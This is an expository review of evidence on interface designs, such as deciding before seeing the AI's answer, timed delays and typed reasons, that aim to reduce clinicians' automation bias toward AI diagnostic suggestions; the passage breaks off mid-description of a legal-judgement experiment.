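# Interface designs that slow clinicians down before they accept AI suggestions, and the evidence on their effect

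## Why do clinicians accept wrong AI suggestions, and how is this measured?

Medical AI systems mark suspicious areas on scans or propose diagnoses, and in most uses a clinician decides whether to accept each suggestion. Clinicians sometimes accept suggestions without checking them, including wrong ones. Some designers try to prevent this with friction, meaning interface features that deliberately make an action slower or more effortful. An interface might hide the suggestion until the clinician has recorded a judgement, or require a typed reason before the clinician can accept it. Whether such features work depends on why clinicians accept wrong advice and how researchers count it.

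In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 cases with and without an AI program's marks for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall that can burst. Some marks were false alarms. One flagged an infundibulum, a slight, harmless, funnel-shaped widening where a small branch leaves its parent artery. In the false-alarm cases, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks but in only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. Experience seems to have protected them here, though it has not fully done so in other experiments.

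Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without weighing the other evidence. A clinician who adopts a wrong output, as the inexperienced readers did, makes an error of commission, while one who misses a problem because the system did not flag it makes an error of omission.

Clinicians can also be misled when an AI fails to flag something. In July 2026 a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham published an eye-tracking study of ten mammography readers, who read 60 examinations alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI product. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that on the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. On the 14 examinations where the AI gave a false alarm, they correctly cleared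 39% with the AI, up from 21% unaided. Both changes are in the direction of recalling fewer women, so part of the lost sensitivity may reflect a general drop in readers' willingness to recall between the two rounds. The eye-tracking data suggest that the missing marks also mattered, since readers looked slightly less often and for slightly shorter periods when the AI had missed a cancer.

### Why experts accept wrong advice

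Clinicians accept wrong suggestions partly because they reasonably trust a system that has usually been right. In an issue brief, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes how people monitor highly reliable systems poorly. If a model rarely errs, clinicians may grow less watchful and miss its few errors. Time pressure and a heavy workload make over-reliance more likely. AHRQ also notes that hospitals often introduce AI to reduce mental effort, and clinicians may review its output less carefully to get that benefit.

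Checking also takes more effort for some suggestions than for others. A radiologist can check a marked spot on a mammogram by looking at it, but a physician checking a proposed diagnosis for a complicated patient has to do much of the reasoning needed to make a diagnosis without AI. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) suggests this as a possible reason why AI has helped clinicians more with images than with open-ended diagnosis, though no trial in the review tested it. Psychologists often describe the problem in terms of quick, intuitive thinking and slow, analytical thinking, but a clinician who lacks the relevant knowledge may gain little from deliberating longer.

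Clinicians also accept wrong advice when it is attributed to a human. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Sánchez reports that the physicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels.

### Why the acceptance rate is not enough

The simplest measure to collect is the acceptance rate, the share of AI suggestions that users accept. It counts right and wrong suggestions together, so researchers need two other rates to distinguish good use from bad. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong suggestions that users accept, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right suggestions that users reject.

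Suppose three clinicians use an AI system that gives a yes-or-no answer in 1,000 cases and is right in 900 of them. When a clinician rejects the AI's answer, the opposite answer becomes final.

| Clinician | Right suggestions accepted (of 900) | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 100) | Acceptance rate | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 880 | 20 | 90% | 20% | 2.2% | 40 |
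| B | 810 | 90 | 90% | 90% | 10% | 180 |
| C | 900 | 100 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100 |

Clinicians A and B have the same acceptance rate, yet B makes more than four times as many wrong decisions. B accepts 90% of suggestions whether they are right or wrong, and so does no better than chance at telling them apart. Clinician C accepts every suggestion without checking but still makes fewer errors than B, because C accepts all the correct ones.

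The arithmetic behind this is short. Let *p* be the share of suggestions that are right, *O* the over-reliance rate and *U* the under-reliance rate. Then

acceptance rate = *p*(1 − *U*) + (1 − *p*)*O*.

Even when *p* is known, this equation has two unknowns. If *p* and the acceptance rate are both 90%, it reduces to *O* = 9*U*, so over-reliance could be anything from zero to 100%, with under-reliance between zero and about 11%.

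Measuring the two rates separately requires knowing which suggestions were right, for example from a biopsy or later follow-up. Click logs do not contain that information, which limits what a vendor can learn by monitoring acceptance rates. Sánchez makes a similar point about override rates. Clinicians may almost never override a system because they accept its suggestions uncritically, because the model is accurate, or because the cases are easy. A high override rate may reflect vigilance or alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing warnings unread after seeing too many.

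### What the experiments found

In an early experiment on automation bias in AI-aided mammography, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the system was fake. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

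Inexperienced radiologists assigned mammograms to the right BI-RADS category 79.7% of the time when the AI suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists did so 81.3% and 24.8% of the time, and very experienced radiologists 82.3% and 45.5%. Because BI-RADS has several categories, a reader can reject a wrong suggestion and still choose a wrong category, so over-reliance was at most about 80%, 75% and 55% in the three groups. Under-reliance can be measured directly, since each group rejected roughly a fifth of the right suggestions. The very experienced group had only five members, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), so its figures are the least certain.

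Among trainees, too, the effect of wrong AI suggestions varied with experience. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), residents in a breast-imaging simulation chose the right management in 126 of 150 assessments when the AI's risk estimate was correct and in 101 of 150 when the researchers had made it wrong. Diagnostic accuracy fell among early-stage residents but stayed stable among advanced ones.

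A clinician who gives a wrong answer after wrong AI advice might have made the same mistake alone. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) therefore tested each expert twice in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. Their 28 participants, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with a real AI model's estimates on the screen. Direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true percentage. In 38 cases, an expert who had been correct alone switched to an incorrect estimate after seeing an incorrect one from the AI, which researchers call a negative consultation.

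Rosbach and colleagues report a 7% rate of automation bias, which is those 38 cases divided by all 560 AI-aided estimates. That total includes estimates where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. An over-reliance rate divides by only the wrong suggestions, so it must be higher. For instance, if the AI had been on the wrong side of the line in a quarter of the 560 estimates, the same 38 cases would give a rate of 27%.

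In another 29 cases, a correct AI estimate led an expert to correct a mistake. Harmful switches toward the AI thus outnumbered helpful ones, even though the experts' estimates moved closer to the truth on average. Without a time limit, their mean distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points. A tool can therefore improve average accuracy and still push people across a threshold that matters for treatment. The exact counts call for some caution, because no group estimated twice without the AI, and some experts would probably have crossed the threshold on a second look anyway.

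*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, March 2026), the group's longer analysis of the same experiment, examined anchoring, the pull that a number exerts on a person's own estimate. It divided the distance an expert moved from the unaided estimate by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the AI's figure. An expert who said 20% alone, saw 40% from the AI and settled on 30% would score 0.5. The average was 0.51. Giving advice half the weight is often reasonable when it is independent of one's own view, so the average alone doesn't prove that the experts were at fault. It is more worrying that the pull persisted, though more weakly, when the AI's estimate was poor.

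Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The average score was 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it. Negative consultations were equally common in both conditions (19 of 280 estimates in each), but the estimates in them were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Participants who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so clinicians' own sense of certainty may not protect them from accepting wrong suggestions.

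Since experience helps only partly, another possible remedy is to teach clinicians about AI. Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of such training, including practice in evaluating AI output critically. *NEJM AI* published the trial in 2026, and the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* also reports it. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

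Blinded assessors scored the physicians' reasoning at 84.9% on average with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the planted errors, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups looked at the advice, although doing so was optional. The trial shows that physicians who had this training could still be misled. It does not show how much the training helped because, as Sánchez points out, there was no untrained group. Both groups also had access to ChatGPT, so the trial does not show whether the misled physicians did worse than they would have done without AI.

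Clinicians might still catch a faulty system over time by watching what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with 223 physicians in two online experiments. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one an experimental drug. A simulated AI had labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as barely sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

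In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. The physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but their average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, so 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and their average ratings of the drug's effectiveness were 67.6 and 47.2, respectively.

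The labels also shaped the evidence that the physicians collected. A physician who treats 27 of 30 patients in a group sees only three untreated, too few to show reliably how many would have recovered anyway. In the first experiment, the physicians' general attitudes to AI and how reliable they thought this AI was did not predict whom they treated.

Vinas and colleagues concede that the physicians' deference may have been reasonable, because they knew nothing about the disease and medical training teaches them to follow established classifications unless they have strong grounds to object. This justifies the early treatment decisions better than the final ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes. Attributing the labels to an AI may also have had little effect, since the same researchers had earlier found the same pattern among lay internet users who were not told that the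 labels came from an AI.

### What planted errors can and cannot show

Researchers plant errors because naturally occurring ones can be rare. If a product errs in one case out of 50, a reader must work through an average of 600 cases to encounter 12 errors. Planting errors also lets researchers hold everything else constant. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, both groups worked on the same six cases, so random assignment makes the altered advice the most likely cause of the difference in their scores.

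These experiments use unrealistically high error rates. Dratsch and colleagues made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong, and Qazi and colleagues made three of six wrong. Sánchez judges that the rate in the mammography experiment is far above that of systems in clinical use, and concludes that the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong suggestions, but not how large the effect is in routine screening. Such experiments could understate or overstate how often clinicians accept wrong suggestions. Readers who keep meeting errors may become suspicious and catch more of them than they would at work, where a long run of correct suggestions has lowered their guard. But participants may also be less careful than they would be at work, because their mistakes don't harm patients.

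People read differently in a test. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024), radiologists without AI read a set of mammograms with an unusually high share of cancers. They had markedly higher sensitivity, and raised markedly more false alarms, than the radiologists who first read the same mammograms in routine screening. Planted errors may also look different from the ones a real model makes. Rosbach and colleagues therefore used a working model, which was highly accurate on only about half of the images.

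The AI's error rate matters most when researchers test a design meant to slow clinicians down. Such a design might cut over-reliance from 60% to 40% but raise under-reliance from 5% to 10%. In an experiment with 1,000 suggestions, half of them wrong, clinicians would then accept 100 fewer wrong suggestions and reject 25 more right ones. With 1,000 suggestions from a product that errs in 2% of cases, they would accept four fewer wrong suggestions and reject 49 more right ones.

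## What designs slow a clinician down, and where did the idea come from?

The idea of slowing clinicians down is older than medical AI. In a diagnostic time-out, a doctor stops before settling on a diagnosis and goes over the evidence again. With a diagnostic checklist, the doctor works through questions that are otherwise easy to skip. Both are cognitive forcing functions, steps that interrupt quick judgement and make a person reason before going on.

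The usual justification for these designs is dual-process theory, which distinguishes quick thinking (System 1) from slow thinking (System 2). A dermatologist who recognises a common rash at a glance is using System 1. Quick thinking is usually right, and expertise depends heavily on it, but it also produces predictable errors, such as sticking with the first diagnosis that fits. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, cite medical research suggesting that diagnostic errors very often come from bias and faulty synthesis of information rather than missing knowledge. If so, a well-timed interruption might be sufficient, because the doctor often knows enough to correct the mistake. The paper also cites studies in which interrupting clinicians during a decision improved diagnosis more than teaching them about bias beforehand.

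Not every such interruption works. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) reports a randomised trial, without AI, of a checklist called SLOW. The letters prompted users to ask whether they were sure, look for what was lacking, consider the opposite and think of the worst case. Participants, nearly all of them doctors, answered questions about ten short written cases, each designed to set off a particular bias. After each case, half the participants had to complete the checklist before they could go on. A clock on the screen counted up to create time pressure.

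The checklist group got an average of 2.8 cases right and the control group 3.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The checklist group took about 25 minutes in total and the control group about 23, so the tool barely slowed people down. O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether participants clicked through it.

The researchers wanted 168 participants for their trial and recruited 300, but about three quarters dropped out or gave unusable answers, which left 37 in each group. The result still counts against the checklist, because they had hoped for about one more correct answer in ten and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.94 fewer to 0.45 more. They also asked 20 students and doctors in Edinburgh to think aloud while solving the cases. Those who used the checklist liked it, changed their minds slightly more often and made safer plans for the patient. Clinicians can evidently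 find a forcing function helpful without becoming more accurate.

### Eight designs for AI tools

An AI tool can interrupt the user at more points than a paper checklist can, because the designer controls when the suggestion appears and what the user must do to accept it. One example is a confirmation step, where the user must click, tick a box or type a reason before accepting or rejecting a suggestion.

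| Design | What the user sees | Mental step it should trigger | How a hurried user can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide first | The case alone; the suggestion appears once the user has recorded a judgement | Forming an independent opinion, then accounting for any disagreement | Enter a careless first answer and switch to the AI's |
| Show on request | A button that reveals the suggestion | Trying the case before deciding whether to ask for help | Press the button at once in every case |
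| Timed delay | A message that the AI is working, then the suggestion | Forming a hypothesis while waiting | Do something else until the suggestion appears |
| Warning | A message that the suggestion may be wrong or conflicts with other information | Looking at the evidence again | Dismiss the message unread |
| Confirmation step (click or tick) | A second button or a box to tick | Asking "do I really mean this?" | Click twice out of habit |
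| Typed reason | A text field asking why the user accepts or rejects the suggestion | Putting the grounds for the decision into words | Type "agree" or paste a stock phrase |
| Partial answer | Part of the AI's answer or reasoning, with the rest held back | Working out the missing part | Guess the rest, or treat the visible part as the whole answer |
| Explanation to be checked | The suggestion with reasons, such as a highlighted area of a scan | Comparing the reasons with the evidence | Read only the suggestion |

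Some of these designs can be soft stops, which are warnings the user can dismiss, or hard stops, which block the action until the user meets a condition. A required text field is a hard stop, but the software can only require the user to type something. A more specific question might help. In *AI in the hands of imperfect users*, Kostick-Quenet and Gerke (2022) imagine a physician using an AI estimate of a patient's chance of surviving for a year after a procedure. On their proposed checklist, the physician would list the other clinical, psychosocial or environmental factors, or expert opinions, consulted to corroborate or challenge the estimate. Such an answer is harder to fake than "agree", because a colleague could compare it with the patient's record.

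Which action the designer makes harder also matters. An interface that demands a reason only when the clinician rejects a suggestion makes accepting easier than rejecting. *SimClinician* (2025) simulated psychologists working with a diagnostic AI and found that adding confirmation clicks to overrides raised the acceptance rate. No real clinicians took part, but the increase is consistent with people avoiding extra clicks.

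An explanation is the weakest form of friction in the table because users don't have to read it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is consistent with explanations making all advice slightly more persuasive.

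### The first experiment with AI advice

Buçinca and colleagues began from this weakness. They argued that people rarely work through each explanation and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence, and that the mere presence of an explanation can make this impression more favorable. They knew of no earlier design made specifically to reduce over-reliance on AI that had been shown to work. Their experiment therefore added forcing functions to an AI that already provided explanations.

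The analysis covered 199 lay people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate replacement of similar flavour, each from a list of about ten options. The AI was simulated, and it identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of meals. In the rest, it suggested replacing an ingredient that was already low in carbohydrate.

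There were three kinds of interface. Some participants worked without AI. Others saw the suggestion immediately, with an explanation of how much carbohydrate each substitution would save and how similar it would taste. In one version, the AI also stated its confidence when it was unsure. The forcing designs gave the same explanation but delayed it in one of three ways:

- Participants had to press a button to see the suggestion.
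- Participants made their own choice first and could then revise it.
- Participants waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

Each person used two interfaces, with 12 scored meals in each block.

| Outcome | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
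| AI's wrong ingredient removed (over-reliance) | not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Best removal and replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Best removal and replacement, meals where the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

The forcing designs cut over-reliance on the choice of ingredient from 64% to 48%, and participants got more than three times as many of those choices right. They still did much worse than people who saw the same meals without AI. For the full decision, including the replacement, correct answers increased, but the fall in over-reliance from 30% to 26% was not statistically significant.

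Overall accuracy in choosing the ingredient rose by only one point. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so a 19-point gain on those meals should have raised overall accuracy by nearly five points. The averages imply that when the AI was right, participants chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately, and about 67% of the time with the forcing designs. This estimate is rough, because the averages come from separate statistical models, and the gap could be chance. But it suggests that the forcing designs also made people reject some good advice. A participant who accepted every suggestion would have chosen the right ingredient 75% of the time, which is higher than the average in any group.

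The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over pressing a button or waiting.

Users rated the forcing designs as more complex than the immediate suggestions, at 2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale. Trust and willingness to use the system were also slightly lower, but the differences were not significant across all participants. When the AI was wrong, people tended to perform best with the interfaces they trusted and liked least, and this correlation is better evidence for a trade-off. A hospital that chose the interface its staff preferred could end up with the one that lets the most errors through.

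### Who benefits from being made to think?

Buçinca and colleagues also used a four-item questionnaire to measure need for cognition, a personality trait reflecting how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, and split participants at the median score. Among high scorers, the forcing designs reduced over-reliance on the AI's choice of ingredient from 77% to 57%. Among low scorers, over-reliance fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. With the forcing designs, only the high scorers made significantly more fully correct decisions when the AI was wrong.

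The researchers concluded that forcing functions mainly help people who already like to think, and might widen the gap between them and others. They based this on separate tests in the two halves of the sample, but a significant result in one half and a non-significant one in the other do not establish that the halves differ. When the AI was wrong, both groups found the right ingredient significantly more often with forcing functions, rising from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers. Oddly, only the high scorers trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the immediate suggestions.

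Whether any of this carries over to clinicians is uncertain. Buçinca and colleagues expected it to, because experts also rely on mental shortcuts. But a radiologist knows far more about mammograms than most people know about carbohydrates, and has more to lose from a mistake.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2022) suggests a competing explanation for the effect of forcing designs, in which people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit. On this view, someone who accepts a suggestion without reading it may have decided, reasonably or not, that checking isn't worth the effort, and a forcing function works by changing the effort involved. In the experiments, online workers solved mazes with an AI's help. Turn-by-turn directions did not reduce over-reliance at any level of difficulty, according to Stanford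 HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* This fits the explanation, since following written directions through a maze is itself hard work.

The two accounts lead to different advice for designers. If clinicians accept wrong suggestions without thinking, almost any interruption should help. If they accept them to save effort, a delay that doesn't make checking easier may achieve little, and showing the relevant scan or laboratory result next to the suggestion would be better.

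### Later experiments outside medicine

A later study, *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong et al., 2025), tested partial explanations, which give some of the AI's reasoning and leave the user to work out the rest. These reduced over-reliance. De Jong (2026) reports in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that need for cognition also mattered in this experiment, as did the difficulty of the task. Participants engaged with the partial explanation when they felt able to reason the problem out themselves, and otherwise fell back on the AI's suggestion. This is a problem for medicine, because clinicians may be least able to fill in the gaps in the cases that need the most scrutiny.

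Generative AI poses a different problem because the user has to judge a long document rather than a single answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 online participants five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Each task came with a plan and a draft that the researchers had generated with GPT-4o, and three of the five plans contained a planted error. One group answered a question about what the AI had assumed in a step of its plan. Another picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether it identified the planted error.

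The group asked about assumptions had the lowest over-reliance, and Ghosh and colleagues present that prompt as the most effective. However, its over-reliance was significantly lower than the what-if group's but not the control group's. In a further analysis that adjusted for the task and for differences between participants, people asked about assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback. Because the two analyses conflict, the experiment is poor evidence that either prompt works better than a plain "Proceed" button.

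The researchers meant the what-if question to make people imagine alternative outcomes, but in interviews with 12 other participants, many said they used it to check the plan's logic. The third column of the table of designs above therefore describes what designers intended, which may differ from how people use the designs. Participants in the main experiment rated the two prompts together as more helpful than either alone, though the combination did not significantly reduce over-reliance.

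Users also differ in how much interruption they will tolerate. *Drag or Traction* (2026), a study of designers who used AI to generate ideas, describes one participant who copied the AI's output word for word but rejected the friction outright. Another stopped tolerating it in the last part of the session. De Jong expects similar trouble in professional work. Experts who can already evaluate advice may find it tedious to wait for it, and people who see the same prompt repeatedly may learn to answer it without thinking, much as alert fatigue leads them to dismiss warnings. Most experiments on forcing functions last a single session, which is too short to show whether this happens.

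### Is interruption enough?

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who studies how people use data to make decisions, raised a more basic doubt in a 2022 blog post. She was oddly disappointed by reports from several fields that making people stop and think improved their decisions. She argued that if a simple interruption fixes a problem, people weren't really deliberating in the first place, and the experiment has mostly measured inattention. The harder cases are those in which people reason carefully from mistaken beliefs. A doctor who wrongly believes that an AI system is reliable for a certain kind of patient could pause for 30 seconds and still accept its bad advice.

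Hullman accepted that forcing functions address important problems and that their effects may be large compared with those of other remedies. In a follow-up comment, she proposed using them as a baseline. The effect of a bare interruption shows how much attention alone can achieve, and a more elaborate aid, such as a new kind of explanation, should have to improve on that. Buçinca and colleagues' 30-second wait is a useful baseline of this kind because it added only time to the explanation. The decide-first design did not significantly outperform it.

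Tim Miller makes a related criticism in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). A forcing function may make users consider other options, but the explanation they eventually see covers only the option the AI chose. A physician who suspects the AI's diagnosis is wrong gets no help assessing the alternatives. Miller would rather have the machine provide evidence for and against several hypotheses and leave the choice to the user.

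### The case for "frictional AI"

Federico Cabitza and colleagues at the University of Milano-Bicocca have developed a version of this approach. They introduced it in *Programmed Inefficiencies in DSS-Supported Human Decision Making* (2019) and now use the term "frictional AI" for decision aids that deliberately leave some of the interpretive work to the user. *Never tell me the odds* (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to the design theorist Donald Norman, who favoured ease of use but warned that a task should stay hard enough to hold a person's attention.

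Cabitza and colleagues' strongest argument is that an AI that delivers finished answers may gradually erode clinicians' ability to judge cases for themselves, and that this danger grows as the AI becomes more accurate, because clinicians have less reason to question it. Friction could then be worthwhile even if it prevented few errors today, because it would preserve the ability to catch errors later. They concede that this is a conjecture in need of strong evidence, but argue that in a field as risky as medicine, designers should treat it as true until someone disproves it. That is a lot to ask, because friction has drawbacks too, and a precautionary rule could equally favour whichever interface produces the fewest errors now.

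Their own experiment did not test the conjecture. Sixteen orthopaedic doctors (ten specialists and six residents) examined 18 spinal x-rays for fractures. After a doctor recorded a diagnosis, the system retrieved three similar x-rays whose correct diagnoses were known, two that matched the doctor's answer and one with the opposite diagnosis. The doctor then gave a final answer. The system never offered its own diagnosis, so the doctors had no AI suggestion to accept or reject.

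Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, which was not statistically significant. The doctors changed only 16 of their 288 diagnoses, correcting 11 mistakes and introducing five. Cabitza and colleagues regard this as encouraging, but no group looked at the x-rays a second time without the similar cases, so the cases may not have caused the improvement. The residents rated the aid as more useful than the specialists did, yet none of the residents became more accurate.

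The group has since moved towards showing clinicians opposing views. *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* (Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, 2025) describes a design in which the clinician sees two competing diagnoses, each with a persuasive justification, and has to decide between them. The aim is partly ethical, because clinicians must be able to defend their decisions and take responsibility for them, which is harder if the decisions don't feel like their own. The researchers were still collecting data from medical students and clinicians when they described the design. Advocates of friction do not expect one interface to suit every task. Cabitza and Campagner compared ways of combining clinicians' judgement with AI and found that the traditional arrangement was the most accurate for reading electrocardiograms, but not for MRI scans, x-rays or endoscopy.

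## Does it help to decide before seeing the AI's answer?

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, built a screen designed for veterinary radiologists to record their own answers before seeing the AI's. The radiologist sees a dog's x-ray beside a list of 33 possible findings. For each finding, they estimate how likely it is, mark it present or absent, and can ask for a colleague's opinion. Pressing a button then reveals the AI's confidence in each finding, with a red triangle beside those it rates at 60% or higher. The radiologist can change any answer before moving to the next x-ray, but cannot return to an earlier x-ray. Every finding is initially set to "absent", so someone in a hurry could press the button without reading the x-ray.

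Deciding before seeing the AI's answer will not necessarily help. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, sets out two predictions, which could both be correct. The first is that over-reliance will fall, because people who have already interpreted a case can compare the suggestion with their own reading, which should make a wrong one easier to spot. The second is that under-reliance will rise, because people who have taken a position may defend it against a suggestion that is right. Fogliato and colleagues add that reopening a finished analysis takes effort, much like returning to a task after an interruption.

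### The second-reader rule in mammography

In radiology, the decide-first approach is much older than current AI. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on a scan. Manufacturers labelled early mammography products for use only after the radiologist had read the scan unaided. Software used this way is called a second reader.

The rule is easy to understand given how weak the early software was. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003) used 120 sets of mammograms that had been read as normal at screening, including 31 from women whose cancer was found before the next round. The software made almost three marks per woman. It marked the site of the cancer in only 16 of the 31 cancer cases, so a radiologist who looked only at the marked areas would have missed about half of the cancers. It also put at least one mark on 73 of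 the 89 cancer-free sets.

Nineteen radiologists read the set with and without CAD. They identified cancer in 42.1% of readings of the cancer cases with CAD, up from 32.2% without it, and recalled cancer-free women in 23.9% of readings, up from 16.9%. That is 58 more correct readings of cancer cases and 118 more false alarms. Some increase in false alarms is expected when CAD is used as a second reader, because its marks can only add suspicion to a completed reading and so never lead a radiologist to drop a recall.

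The rule also kept the radiologist's opinion independent. European guidelines call for two radiologists to read each screening mammogram separately. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* (Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2012) reviewed the proposal that CAD could replace one of them. However, a label can't prevent radiologists from viewing the marks before they finish their own reading, and there is little documentation of how closely they followed the order in daily work.

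Developers later validated many products for concurrent reading, in which the AI's marks are on the screen from the start. In several chest CT studies covered by the European Society of Thoracic Imaging's guide *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* (2023), concurrent reading was faster than second reading and only minimally less accurate. The guide describes the evidence as limited and varied, and many of the studies tested a single task, such as finding lung nodules, whereas a radiologist reporting a whole scan has many other things to look for.

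### Less agreement with the AI, right or wrong

Fogliato and colleagues recruited 19 veterinary radiologists who worked for Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each read the same 40 x-rays with help from an AI system the company was thinking of deploying. Eight radiologists used the decide-first screen, while the other 11 saw the AI's output from the start. The researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of a separate panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had reported it.

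Radiologists who saw the AI from the start reported 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% in the decide-first group. Findings near the 60% cut-off give cleaner evidence that the flag itself influenced them, because the AI's confidence is almost the same on either side but the red triangle appears only above. With the AI visible from the start, radiologists reported 20% of the findings just below the cut-off and 48% of those just above, compared with 25% and 40% in the decide-first group. The triangle mattered most for findings that did not need urgent care. When the AI flagged a critical finding, the two groups reported it about equally often (67% and 65%), perhaps because radiologists look harder for those anyway.

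The researchers judged whether the AI's suggestions were right using findings on which radiologists tend to agree, where the correct answer is clearest. When the AI was wrong, the decide-first group was correct 66% of the time, compared with 62% for the other group. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. Both differences are in the predicted direction, but there were too few participants for either to be conclusive.

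Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI errs. Suppose that deciding first adds *g* points of accuracy when the AI is wrong and costs *l* points when it is right, and that a share *p* of its suggestions are right. Overall accuracy then rises only if

(1 − *p*)*g* > *pl*.

With *g* = 4 and *l* = 2, as in this experiment, deciding first would improve accuracy only if the AI were right less than two thirds of the time, and this AI was right on 94% of all findings. Overall accuracy was 90% in the decide-first group and 91% in the other, so the radiologists in both groups would have scored higher by copying the AI. But the formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, and a hospital might accept slightly lower overall accuracy if following the AI's wrong suggestions were more dangerous than rejecting its correct ones.

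The radiologists who decided first revised only about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's. They were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, and they rated the AI as less useful. This looks like the commitment that the second prediction describes, though radiologists who had read thousands of x-rays may have trusted themselves more than the AI.

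Deciding first did not take longer, which surprised the researchers. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per x-ray. One likely reason is that people who barely reconsider their answers spend little time doing so. The radiologists' speeds also varied widely, from an average of just over a minute to more than six, so the experiment could have missed a modest delay.

### Does a good first judgement survive?

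A correct first judgement protects the patient only if the clinician keeps it after seeing a wrong suggestion. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested this with lay people and a legal task. In their first experiment, 150 participants in Spain read testimony from three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI gave the right assessment in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. One group judged each case before seeing the AI's assessment, then confirmed or modified that assessment. The other group confirmed or modified the AI's assessment first, then gave their own judgement once it was no longer on the screen.

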